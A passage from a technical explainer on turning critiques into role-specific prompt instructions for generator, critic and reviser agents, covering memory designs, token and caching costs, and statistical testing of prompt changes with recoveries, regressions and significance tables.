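| The reviser read a correct critique, worked out the rise of 8 dollars, and added it to 50 instead of 40 | Reviser | "When a critique corrects an amount, redo every later step from the corrected amount." |

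If the generator wrongly answered 50 and the critic approved it, both made a mistake, and each may need its own instruction. The generator's instruction is probably more useful, because if it works, there is no error to catch or revise. Even a correct critique may be ignored, as often happened in Yang and colleagues' pipeline.

The critic's instruction needs more careful wording because it can cause false alarms. A critic that has just read a rule about percentages may reject the correct answer to the café question, where both percentages refer to the same 50 customers. A critic's prompt might originally read:

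```
You check solutions to maths problems.
Find the first wrong step and explain what is wrong with it.
If every step is right, reply "No error".
```

With the new instruction and its exception, it becomes:

```
You check solutions to maths problems.
Find the first wrong step and explain what is wrong with it.
If every step is right, reply "No error".
```

Checks for particular kinds of question:
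- When percentages are applied one after another, check that the
  solution computes each on the latest amount. This does not
  apply to percentages that refer to the same total.
```

The developer should also reread the old text. If that text had told the critic to check only the arithmetic, the new line would contradict it. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting one agent's role prompt from a summary of that agent's failures, with a warning not to assume that the original prompt is correct.

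In systems with more agents, it may not be obvious from the record which role is at fault. In *Experience as a Compass* (2026), a coordinating model reads the whole attempt and names the agent mainly responsible, but this is only the model's judgment. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents one at a time, starting with the last and working backwards, by adding a hint to the agent's prompt and rerunning the system. It then changes the prompt of the first agent whose hint leads to a correct result. Comparing that agent's outputs with and without the hint shows what the new instruction should achieve.

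A hint to a single agent fixed 186 of 244 failures across five tasks. Hints to all the agents fixed only four more, so most failures didn't need changes to several prompts. Testing hints to choose which agent to change raised accuracy by 1.4 points on HotpotQA and 3.8 points on a privacy task, compared with a version without this test. The full method, which also groups similar corrections before writing them into a prompt, raised GPT-5-mini's score on MATH from 76.5% to 87.6%. GEPA, which doesn't test which agent could repair a failure, reached 86.4%.

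As Chu and colleagues acknowledge, the test identifies an agent that can repair a failure, which isn't necessarily the one that caused it. This matters in a loop that ends with a reviser, because their hints can contain the correct answer. A reviser given such a hint could just write "48", and the test would wrongly identify the reviser as the cause of the generator's mistake. Reading the record is safer in such a loop.

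### One list for each role, or one for all

Several studies suggest that separate lists work better than a shared one, though a shared list is simpler to maintain. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), a team of coding agents did better on all three measures when each agent had its own memory than when the agents used a shared memory or a mixture of the two. The paper attributes this to agents sometimes retrieving lessons learned by agents with other jobs. *VETR* (2026) describes a system for graphics tasks in which a generator and a verifier normally keep separate memories. Merging the memories raised the system's two error measures by 12.7% and 23.7% over 280 tasks.

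*G-Memory* (2025) reports that most existing memory designs did not consistently help teams of agents, and attributes this partly to a lack of role-specific memory. Which role lacks memory can also matter. In *LEGOMem* (2025), which automates office workflows, results were best when both the planning agent and the agents under it had memories, and noticeably worse when the planner had none.

These experiments concern whole memories, not short reasoning instructions, and none of them used a generator, critic and reviser. *CAP-CoT* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment on reasoning. One model plays a solver, a challenger that writes plausible but flawed solutions, and a feedback agent that compares their solutions. The system discards comments that don't identify a clear weakness, rewrites the rest as general directives, merges similar ones, and adds up to a fixed number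 of them to the role prompts. For example, the comment that one step kept $x=2$ after squaring an equation became a directive to check every candidate solution against the original constraints.

With GPT-4o-mini, the initial solver prompt scored 82.5% on MATH. Adding the feedback agent raised this to 83.8%, and adding the challenger as well raised it to 87.2%. The feedback agent did not see the correct answers. Only the solver answered the test questions, so the experiment measures the value of instructions for a generator, not for a critic or reviser.

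No published experiment appears to have added de-duplicated feedback as instructions to the prompts of a generator, a critic and a reviser, then measured the effect on reasoning accuracy for each role. A proper test would switch the instructions on and off separately in each prompt, which gives $2^3 = 8$ versions to compare.

### Append, retrieve or route

The developer must also decide how much of a role's list to include for each question. Suppose a restaurant bill is 50 dollars before a 10% tax and a 20% tip, both calculated on the price of the food. The total is $50 + 5 + 10 = 65$ dollars. A generator that follows the instruction about successive percentages might instead calculate $50 \times 1.1 \times 1.2 = 66$. A second instruction, to compute tax and tip on the original bill, would prevent this error, but it would produce a wrong answer to the price question if the generator applied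 it there.

| Choice | What the role reads | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Append everything | The whole list, on every call | The generator follows the wrong one of the two percentage instructions, or the list outgrows the context window |
| Retrieve by question | A few instructions that seem to match | The search misses the instruction about bills, or returns only the one about successive changes |
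| Route by task type | The list for one type of task | The router picks the wrong list, or splits the critiques among so many lists that none contains enough |

#### Appending: SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) appends short instructions to agents' prompts while the agents work. Its planning agent delegates to a web searcher, an analyser and a browser. Each agent has its own system prompt (the standing text that a model reads before the conversation) and learns its own instructions.

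After an error or a completed subtask, GPT-4.1 goes through these steps:

1. It writes two candidate additions of one to three lines each. It sees the agent's role, what just happened, the current system prompt and the instructions already added, with an order not to duplicate any of them.
2. It selects the candidate that best addresses the problem, with a preference for instructions that are actionable, general, brief and new.
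3. It checks again for duplicates, and decides whether the instruction applies only to the current task or to later ones as well. An instruction stays for later tasks only if the model's confidence is at least 0.85.
4. When one category, such as tool use, contains more than ten lasting instructions, it resolves contradictions, deletes instructions that a more general one covers, and merges similar ones.

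Only 320 of 1,570 attempts to write an instruction produced one that the system kept for later tasks. Checks for repetition accounted for 79% of the rejections.

On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require tools such as web search, Pei and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Version | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 32.7 |
| With new instructions | 37.6 |
| Separating task-specific from lasting instructions | 41.2 |
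| Choosing between two candidates | 44.2 |
| Merging and pruning | 46.1 |
| Two sets of prompts, one for speed and one for thoroughness | 57.0 |

The last step looks the most valuable, but it counts a task as solved if either set of prompts solves it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of two conflicting results to trust. Separately, the two sets solved 44.9% and 46.1% of the tasks, which are better estimates of what one system would achieve. The same caution applies to the headline result on Humanity's Last Exam, a rise from 14.2% to 38.6%. The fixed prompts also got two attempts at each task, but two attempts with the same prompt vary less than attempts with different prompts.

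The confidence threshold also had a large effect on the GAIA score, which was 57.0% with a threshold of 0.85, 51.5% with 0.90 and 47.9% with 0.50. These scores are all on the same tasks, so 0.85 may not be the best threshold for other tasks.

The results also depended on where the instructions went in the prompt. The agents solved 46.1% of the tasks with all instructions in the system prompt and 41.2% with all of them in the user's message. They made fewer errors when the instructions were in the user's message, but Pei and colleagues suggest that these agents followed them too literally and stopped too early. With the lasting instructions in the system prompt and the task-specific ones in the user's message, the agents solved only 35.8%. The first two results differ by only eight tasks, but the system prompt seems the sensible place to start.

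Agents with different roles accumulated different lists of instructions. The browser agent accumulated 39 and the web searcher 14. Many of the browser agent's instructions were about efficiency, while many of the planner's were about tools. Pei and colleagues did not measure how much each list contributed to accuracy.

#### Retrieving: a graph of instructions

If a system appends an instruction of at most $B$ tokens after each question, its list can reach $NB$ tokens after $N$ questions. Because the model rereads the list every time, the total it has read by then can reach

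$$B + 2B + \dots + NB = \frac{BN(N+1)}{2}$$

With 30-token instructions and 200 questions, that is 603,000 tokens. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) avoids this growth by limiting how much the generator reads, regardless of how much the system stores.

Their GraphMemory, published in October 2026, stores each instruction with a short key and links it to others that may be useful alongside it. For each question, a model reads only the keys and picks up to six instructions. Code then follows the links for at most two steps, and stops at 12 instructions or 2,500 tokens. When the generator reports using two linked instructions in sequence, the reflector judges whether the combination helped. A link with $S$ units of helpful evidence and $F$ of harmful evidence gets the weight

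$$w = \frac{S+1}{S+F+2}$$

A new link starts with a weight of 0.5. After three helpful uses and one harmful use, its weight is $4/6$, or about 0.67. The search follows the links with the highest weights first.

Farhat and colleagues compared this with ACE, which puts its whole playbook in the prompt:

| Task and model | Accuracy without memory | Accuracy with ACE | Accuracy with GraphMemory | Test tokens, ACE | Test tokens, GraphMemory |
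|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70 | 85 | 81 | 18 million | 1.4 million |
| Formula, Qwen3.8-27B | 67 to 69 | 83 | 84 | 4 million | 0.6 million |
| FiNER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75 | 78 | 75 | 42 million | 9 million |

With Claude, retrieval used 79% to 92% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. On FiNER, retrieval lost the whole benefit of the memory, although it had looked useful on the validation questions, where the best score was 80%. Qwen improved on FiNER from 72% to 77%, but this result could not be compared with ACE because the growing playbook had exceeded the graphics card's memory. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences are uncertain. Retrieval also took 4.7 seconds per Formula question instead of 2.6, because the model has to choose instructions before answering.

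The list of keys still grows with every new instruction, so the bound applies only to what the generator reads. A developer could instead search by embedding, which is faster, but then the similarity of the two percentage instructions would be a problem again.

#### Routing: RIZZ

Routing keeps a separate list for each family of tasks. Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *RIZZ*, let a model create the families as questions arrive. It gives each question a label with two parts, the kind of work and the subject, such as completing code and NumPy arrays. If the kind of work matches an existing list, the system compares the words in the two subject labels, $a$ and $b$:

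$$J(a,b) = \frac{\text{number of words in both}}{\text{number of different words in total}}$$

It reuses the existing list if the result is at least 0.40. For example, "successive percentage changes" and "successive percentage discounts" share two of four words, which gives 0.50, so they would use the same list. "Percentage charges on bill" shares one word out of six with the first label, which gives 0.17, so the restaurant question would start a new one. (An earlier check also joins labels whose embeddings are nearly identical.)

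Each list contains successful answers, if-then rules and a record of mistakes. The system uses a score, based on a known answer or another check, to decide what it may store. It can retrieve rules and successful answers from any list, so it could use a rule about price changes for a question about a bill. It retrieves mistakes only for questions in the same family.

Claude Haiku 4.5's average score on TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks, rose from 0.637 to 0.706. Its accuracy rose from 90.1% to 94.7% on one set of arithmetic questions and from 68.5% to 82.0% on another. But a test with GPT-4o-mini suggests that most of the benefit came from having a memory, not from dividing it into separate lists. The full system scored 0.505, a version with a single list scored 0.485, and a version that didn't show the model its verified memory scored 0.439. Repeated runs of the same system could differ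 by 1.5 points, so the 2-point advantage of separate lists is uncertain.

Routing lowered the score on DS-1000, a set of programming questions, from 0.536 to 0.467. The system had split the questions among about forty lists, most with fewer than ten examples. Merging the lists by programming library didn't help, so Goel and colleagues suspect that the questions had too little in common for any list to be useful.

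Their comparison with ACE shows the risk of letting a list grow without a firm limit. ACE's prompt included an instruction to keep the playbook within 80,000 tokens, but the playbook passed 130,000 on one benchmark. On TRACE, the prompts became too long for Claude to accept, and the score fell to 0.047. Code should therefore enforce the length limit. Some of ACE's low scores also came from the way its answers were scored. On a set of diagnosis questions, the scoring program took the first number in each response as the answer, but ACE's responses often began with a number from the patient's history. In the sample that Goel and colleagues checked, ACE was right about 70% of the time but had received a score of 9%.

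### Recording when an instruction applies

Retrieval and routing both depend on knowing when an instruction applies. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extracts this information from corrections that users give to coding agents. For each correction, a model identifies the requested behaviour, its scope, its conditions and any exceptions. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" (outside libraries) produces a rule for that project, but "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" produces no lasting rule. If the scope is unclear, the system doesn't store a rule.

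Where possible, the system also turns a rule into a check on the agent's work. It writes three to nine examples, including cases that follow the rule, cases that break it, and at least one where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected labels. The system uses the check only if the two sets of labels agree and the check gives the right result on every example.

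A diagnostic test with six models measured how often agents followed 29 requirements that came from one user's past corrections:

| What the agent had | Requirements followed (%) |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6 |
| Memories retrieved by a general memory system, Mem0 | 42.5 |
| All rules | 55.0 |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0 |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1 |

With a list this short, selecting the relevant rules didn't help. In a larger test on two benchmarks, selection reduced violations in all six comparisons, but only by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Checks reduced violations by a further 15 to 16 points on one benchmark and by 0.7 to 2.7 points on the other.

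The methods carry over to critiques better than the scores do, because a critic can be wrong about mathematics, whereas a user is the authority on their own preferences. Task scores also hardly changed when the agents followed more preferences. But scope, conditions and exceptions are just as useful for a reasoning instruction, and the results for checks support giving the critic a version of any instruction the generator often ignores. TellOnce also instructs the agent to put the user's current request ahead of learned rules. A similar line in the generator's prompt could help with the restaurant bill, because the question states what the percentages refer to.

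One experiment used feedback closer to ordinary critiques. Simulated users pointed out problems in the agents' solutions to 60 coding tasks, and Zhou and colleagues then tested the learned rules on 49 new tasks. Before the users gave any new feedback, the quality score rose from 36.4 without the rules to 38.2 with them for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence that the rules transfer, but the gains are small.

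### What a longer prompt costs

A list of 200 instructions with 30 tokens each adds $200 \times 30 = 6{,}000$ tokens to a call. If the generator, critic and reviser are each called once with the list, it adds 18,000 tokens per question. At 1 dollar per million input tokens, the price of Claude Haiku 4.5 in the comparisons above, this costs 1.8 cents per question, or 18 dollars per thousand questions. If the critic and reviser work for four rounds, the list is included in nine calls and adds 54,000 tokens per question.

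The easiest way to save tokens is to divide the list by role. If each instruction goes to only one role, the three prompts together contain 6,000 tokens of instructions instead of 18,000, without any search or router.

Longer prompts can also shorten the answers. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, SCOPE increased the agents' input from 4.9 million to 12.4 million tokens but reduced their output from 469,000 to 288,000. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens ($5 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5), so the shorter output offsets part of the added cost.

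Prompt caching reduces the cost further. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later call begins with exactly the same text. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for the reused part, the 18,000 tokens cost as much as 1,800 ordinary ones, or $1.80 per thousand questions, plus the cost of storing them the first time.

To reuse cached instructions, the developer has to put them before the question, because the model reprocesses everything after the first difference between prompts. Editing an instruction near the top of the list therefore makes the next call more expensive, while adding one at the end leaves the earlier part reusable. Updating the list in batches is also better than updating it after every question. The three roles can share one cached copy only if they use the same model and the common text comes before the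 role descriptions.

Caching weakens the case for retrieval because it lowers the price of a fixed list, but not of retrieved instructions that change with each call. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the usual price, a full list of 200 instructions costs as much per call as 600 ordinary tokens. Twelve retrieved instructions contain 360 tokens, but choosing them also costs money. Retrieval may therefore save little or nothing with 200 instructions, though it could save a lot with 5,000.

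Cached instructions still take up the same space in the context window, and they can conflict or distract the model. For a few hundred instructions, starting with a fixed list for each role seems reasonable. Routing is worth trying when an instruction that helps with one type of question, such as price changes, repeatedly worsens answers to another, such as restaurant bills.

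## Testing an instruction before keeping it

A developer has to compare the prompt with and without the instruction on questions that the reflector hasn't seen, because retesting it on the mistake it came from can't show how it affects other answers.

### The procedure

1. Divide the questions with known answers into three sets before collecting any critiques. The reflector works from the writing set, the developer chooses among instructions with the selection set, and nobody uses the final test set until that choice is final.
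2. Prepare three prompts: the current one, the current one plus the instruction, and the current one plus generic advice of the same length.
3. Run all three on the same selection questions, several times each, with the same model and settings.
4. For each question, record any recovery (wrong to right) or regression (right to wrong).
5. Keep the instruction only if the counts satisfy a rule that the developer wrote down beforehand.
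6. Run the old and new prompts on the final test set once, and report the result whatever it is.

For the percentage instruction, the extra lines in the two new prompts could be:

```
Instruction: When percentages are applied one after another,
             compute each on the latest amount.
Control:     When a question has several steps,
             read it carefully and check every result.
```

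If only 2% of ordinary questions involve successive percentages, an instruction about them can raise overall accuracy by at most 2 points, and a test on ordinary questions will probably not detect the gain. The selection set therefore needs both ordinary questions and a separate group of percentage questions, including lookalikes such as the café question and the restaurant bill.

### Keeping the three sets apart

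If a developer picks the best of several prompts and reports its score on the same questions, the score will be too high, because the winner was partly lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing the winner causes this bias, even though no model is learning the data. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on 30 questions. If their scores vary independently, the best will score about 64% on average.

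A small selection set also leads to worse choices. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports an experiment in which MIPROv2, a program that searches for good prompts, chose from nearly the same candidate instructions using either 16 selection questions or a larger set. On TREC, a question-sorting task, the larger set raised the gain on held-out questions from 5.8 to 11.4 points. In some runs, six to nine candidates tied for the top score on the 16 questions, and the program kept whichever came first.

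Letting test questions into the writing set does more damage. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise a prompt for deciding whether a courtroom statement is hearsay. The number of correct answers on 64 test questions rose from 44 to 47 when GPT-5 hadn't seen those questions, and to 61 when it had received them as feedback. In their main experiments, they told GPT-5 not to reuse any scenario it had seen, even with the names changed. They also searched the resulting prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmarks, which is an easy check for copying but can't detect a paraphrase.

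### How many questions a test needs

If a prompt's true accuracy is $p$ and it answers each of $n$ randomly chosen questions once, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the random error) is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a score is 9.1 points for 30 questions and 2.9 points for 300. The difference between two prompts' scores includes the random error of both, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large if the prompts are tested on different questions. Testing both on the same questions reduces it, because a hard question then lowers both scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for tests with one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score.

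The table uses this rule and the usual 5% significance level, which requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors.

| Questions, each answered once | Standard error of one score | Smallest significant difference, different questions | Smallest significant difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 25 points | 18 points |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 8 points | 6 points |

A single run on one year's 30 AIME problems can detect only very large effects. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,070 questions, and even then a prompt with a true 3-point gain would fall short of the threshold about half the time.

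Repeated runs are the cheaper way to gain precision. The variance of a paired comparison has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. With $K$ answers per question, it is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

Wang found that the randomness of the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two models near 50% accuracy was 11 points without pairing and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers together lowered it to between 2 and 4 points. Two versions of one prompt may differ less from question to question than two models do, so averaging should work at least as well for them. But averaging can't reduce the noise from the choice of questions, since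 ten answers to each of 30 questions still cover only 30 questions.

Instructions need repeated tests even at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable tokens. At that setting, GPT-4o-mini solved four of 30 AIME problems in one of Mitra and Mahmud's runs and three in another, with the same prompt.

### Recoveries, regressions and churn

With $R$ recoveries and $G$ regressions, the net change is $R - G$ and the churn, the number of answers whose correctness changed, is $R + G$. Nine recoveries and eight regressions give a net gain of one and a churn of 17. Accuracy goes up, but this is no evidence of improvement. If an instruction has no effect, each changed answer is as likely to be a recovery as a regression, and 17 changes can't split more evenly than nine to eight.

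The standard test for such counts is McNemar's, which ignores the questions that both prompts got right or both got wrong. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives it as

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(R-G)^2}{R+G}$$

Here the statistic is $1/17 \approx 0.06$, well below the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level. For small counts, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, treating each changed result as a fair coin toss. With a churn of 17, an instruction then needs at least 13 recoveries against four regressions to be significant at the same level.

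A small change in accuracy can still be statistically significant if nearly all the changes go one way. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests whether models accept false answers from a text, reports that one prompt change made DeepSeek-V3 accept 22 false answers it had not accepted before and reject five it had. The difference is only 1.9 points on 902 questions, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 0.2% of the time.

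Some churn occurs even when the prompt stays the same. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $q$, the probability that it gets the question right in one run and wrong in another is $2q(1-q)$. For 30 questions, each with a 90% chance of success, about five results will change on average. A developer can measure this baseline by running the old prompt twice.

#### Nine configurations

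Mitra and Mahmud counted these changes for RFDPO (Reflective Feedback-Driven Prompt Optimization), their tool for revising prompts. GPT-5 rewrites a smaller model's prompt for up to three rounds. From the second round on, GPT-5 sees every answer that its previous edit repaired or broke. The table compares the original and final prompts on the test questions. The p-values come from an exact coin-toss calculation on the published counts, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

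| Task | Model | Test questions | Recoveries | Regressions | Net change | Churn | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (maths) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 | 1.00 |
| PUPA (removing private details) | GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | +4 | 10 | 0.34 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 | 0.002 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 10 | 0.75 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 | 0.01 |
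| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 | 1.00 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 | 1.00 |
| MMLU (six school and university subjects) | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +9 | 25 | 0.11 |

Accuracy rose in seven of the nine configurations, but only two of the gains are distinguishable from chance. Both came from tasks where the prompt can describe exactly what a good response looks like. Churn was at least five times the net change in five configurations.

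The hearsay task also shows that a large gain on the selection questions can nearly disappear on the test. For GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 replaced a one-line task description with a sensible six-step legal procedure. Accuracy on the 25 selection questions rose from 76% to 96%, but the model answered only one more of the 49 test questions correctly, 36 instead of 35. Across all 17 edited prompts, the average gain was 7.9 percentage points on the selection questions and 5.2 on the test questions.

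Showing GPT-5 the effects of its last edit made its edits less disruptive but no more useful. Mitra and Mahmud tested this on the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini, in five runs with a report of which questions that edit had fixed or broken and five runs without it. With the report, 3.1 of the 25 writing questions changed outcome per round, compared with 5.2 without it. The net gains were almost equal, at 0.3 and 0.2 questions per round. Test accuracy fell by 5.3 points with the report and 5.7 without it, so reducing the number of changed outcomes is a poor goal in itself.

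### Is it the advice or just the extra text?

Adding an instruction changes a prompt's length and emphasis as well as its content, so the test needs a control. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) credits feedback about errors only if it beats no intervention and then a placebo with the same form but no useful content. On 40 programming tasks that small models had failed, prompts with real information about errors led to solutions on 10 and the placebo on 12, with four attempts per task in each condition. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a difference of two tasks doesn't show that the prompts are equivalent. But without the placebo, the 10 solutions might have looked like successful learning.

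Testing a reviser requires another control, because the reviser may solve the problem again without using the critique or draft. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) separates the effect of re-solving from the effects of the revision prompt and the draft when one model revises another's answer. For one pair of models on GPQA, re-solving raised accuracy by 14.6 points. The form of the revision prompt lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and the content of the draft raised it by 4.5, but neither change was significant.

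#### What happens when the feedback is wrong

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written feedback acts like the gradient in ordinary training. In the usual "textual gradient" method, a model describes how an answer should improve, then how the prompt should change to produce the better answer, and then rewrites the prompt. If the comparison with gradients holds, false feedback should lead to worse prompts.

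Claude 3.7 Sonnet filled every role. The tasks were GPQA, Web of Lies (logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers), and arithmetic with invented operators. Each run had ten updates, with three questions per update.

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Asked for a new prompt in one step instead of three | No significant difference, except that three steps did better on Web of Lies without a selection set |
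| Gave false "correct answers" as feedback | No significant loss on any task |
| Gave no correct answers | Significant loss only on Web of Lies, without a selection set |
| Showed no questions and asked for a rewording | No significant gain |
| Showed no questions and asked for a better prompt | Gains on GPQA and arithmetic, although feedback did better on arithmetic |
| Continued for 100 updates | No sign of overfitting, and no learning of consistently false answers |

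Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the revisions mainly improve general habits, such as writing out the reasoning or keeping to a length limit. A model can suggest such habits without knowing the right answers. The evidence is weaker for runs that used a selection set, because there were only five per condition, enough to detect only very large effects.

A higher score after adding an instruction doesn't show that the critique behind it was correct, or even that the critique mattered. Repeating the whole process with deliberately false answers tests this, but it takes a lot of extra work.

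One prompt did especially well because of an instruction based on a false claim. In Web of Lies, the right answer is occasionally "unknown", but the model gave that answer too often. A critic wrongly labeled one puzzle as having a definite solution, and the reflector generalized this to all such puzzles. The resulting instruction, never to accept "unknown" prematurely, raised accuracy because "unknown" was rarely right. Similarly, in the running example, the instruction "the final price never equals the original price" would fix the 50-dollar answer. It would pass any test that lacked a question such as a 20% cut followed by a 25% rise, which restores the original price. Test sets therefore need some questions with unusual answers, and the developer should look at the results for those separately.

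In the same work, writing five new prompts per update on Web of Lies and keeping the best one, if it beat the current prompt, did significantly better than accepting every update. Writing one new prompt and keeping it only if it beat the current one did not do significantly better. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having several chances to find a good prompt, and little from rejecting bad ones, which is the usual explanation of why a selection set helps.

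### A rule for acceptance

*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for rejecting bad updates. The initial prompt scored 74.1% on a reasoning task. One update based on a failure raised the score to 88.9%, while one based on a success lowered it to 38.5%. But after 12 failure-based updates without any check, the prompt had grown past 1,000 tokens and its score had fallen to 73.2%.

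STEVE therefore writes feedback only from failures and tests each new prompt on two small groups of questions. Four are questions that the current prompt gets wrong, and 20 come from a pool that the original prompt got right. If $I$ is the improvement in accuracy on the failures and $D$ is the drop on the other group, STEVE accepts the best of three candidates only if

$$I - \lambda_t \max(0, D) > 0, \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1t$$

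where $t$ is the number of the update, starting from zero. The increasing weight makes later changes harder to accept.

This rule can accept a prompt that lowers accuracy. Suppose a new prompt fixes two of the four failures and breaks three of the 20 earlier successes. At the first update, the score is $0.5 - 1.5 \times 0.15 = 0.275$, so the new prompt passes. But if the current prompt is right 80% of the time, the change would repair half of the 20% of answers that are wrong and break 15% of the 80% that are right. Accuracy would rise by 10 points and fall by 12. In general, for a current accuracy $a$, the expected change is

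$$(1-a)I - aD$$

so the break-even weight is $a/(1-a)$, which is 4 at 80% accuracy. STEVE's weights, from 1.5 to 2.6 over 12 updates, suit accuracies between 60% and 72%.

Because a model's answers vary randomly, a question that the current prompt got wrong once may come out right on a second try with the same prompt. Rerunning the current prompt alongside the new one on both groups avoids mistaking this variation for an improvement.

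In an ablation with GPT-3.5 answering the questions, removing the check lowered STEVE's accuracy by 2.1 points on school maths, 1.7 on commonsense questions and 3.5 on counting objects. Writing feedback from successes as well as failures lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 8.6 points. Each test set had only 100 questions, so the small differences are uncertain, although accuracy fell in every case. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, STEVE beat TextGrad, the textual-gradient method it builds on, by 8 and 10 points on two sets of hard puzzles. It led by only 0.1 points on 1,009 maths questions and 0.5 points on 800 programming problems.

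Melcer and colleagues made 100 updates without overfitting, which doesn't fit well with the decline after 12 updates. A stronger model may handle a long prompt better, and STEVE's unchecked version was given only failures. A developer can't assume either result for a new system, and a check is much less trouble than deploying a bad prompt.

A simple rule for a single instruction uses the coin-toss calculation. It sets the number of recoveries needed for significance at the 5% level:

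| Regressions | Recoveries needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 |

The instruction should meet this standard against both the old prompt and the control on the questions it is meant for. These counts assume one comparison per question. With repeated runs, the developer should first average the results for each question, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. On ordinary questions, regressions should stay close to the number seen between two runs of the old prompt. A developer testing many candidate instructions needs a stricter standard, because one in 40 useless instructions could pass by luck.

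Keeping an instruction should depend on more than accuracy. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) checked whether outputs from improved prompts still met the original prompt's other requirements. In all 36 comparisons on HotpotQA, new violations exceeded the variation between two runs of the original prompt, which was at most 0.7%.

Instructions that pass separately can also interfere with one another, so the whole list needs to be compared with no list. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded in 43.8% of online shopping tasks without a playbook of instructions and in 24.3% with the one it had written. Keeping only the parts selected through randomised experiments raised the score to 43.7%, about the same as with no playbook. On AppWorld, the method failed when it used a model's opinion of its success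 instead of the measured result.

### When a prompt can make a difference

Some tasks give a developer little to find, however careful the test. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain this by comparing two kinds of variation. Suppose $N$ prompts each produce $M$ answers to one question, and prompt $n$ has a probability $p_n$ of success. The expected variance of their measured scores is

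$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{M} + \overline{(p-\bar p)^2}$$

where a bar means the average over the $N$ prompts. The first term comes from the randomness of the answers, and the second from real differences between the prompts. If half of 16 prompts succeed 50% of the time and the other half 54%, the second term is 0.0004. It takes 584 answers per prompt to bring the first term down to the same size.

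With the small model Qwen3-4B, the real differences between prompts were larger than the noise on IFBench but smaller than the noise on AIME. Training a second model to write better prompts raised accuracy on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.5% but did not improve it on AIME.

Using more AIME questions didn't solve the problem. Different questions favoured different prompts, so good and bad prompts had similar average scores across all 30. Gao and colleagues therefore searched for small groups of questions on which the prompts' scores differed most, and used only those to train the prompt writer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on later competitions.

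| Questions used for training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, November 2025 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| All 30 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| Best pair | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
| Another highly ranked pair | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| One question | 45.0 | 51.3 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

Surprisingly, training on just two questions can raise scores on new problems by 7 points. The winning prompt contains no lessons about particular errors. It asks the model to write out its unedited thoughts, including doubts and dead ends, which fits Melcer and colleagues' view that general habits explain most improvements. Qwen3-1.7B improved much less, by 1.4 points on AIME 2025. On IFBench, where a good prompt helps with most questions, training on fewer questions made the results worse.

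The two questions served only to find a prompt. The final test still needs many questions that were not chosen for their sensitivity to prompts.

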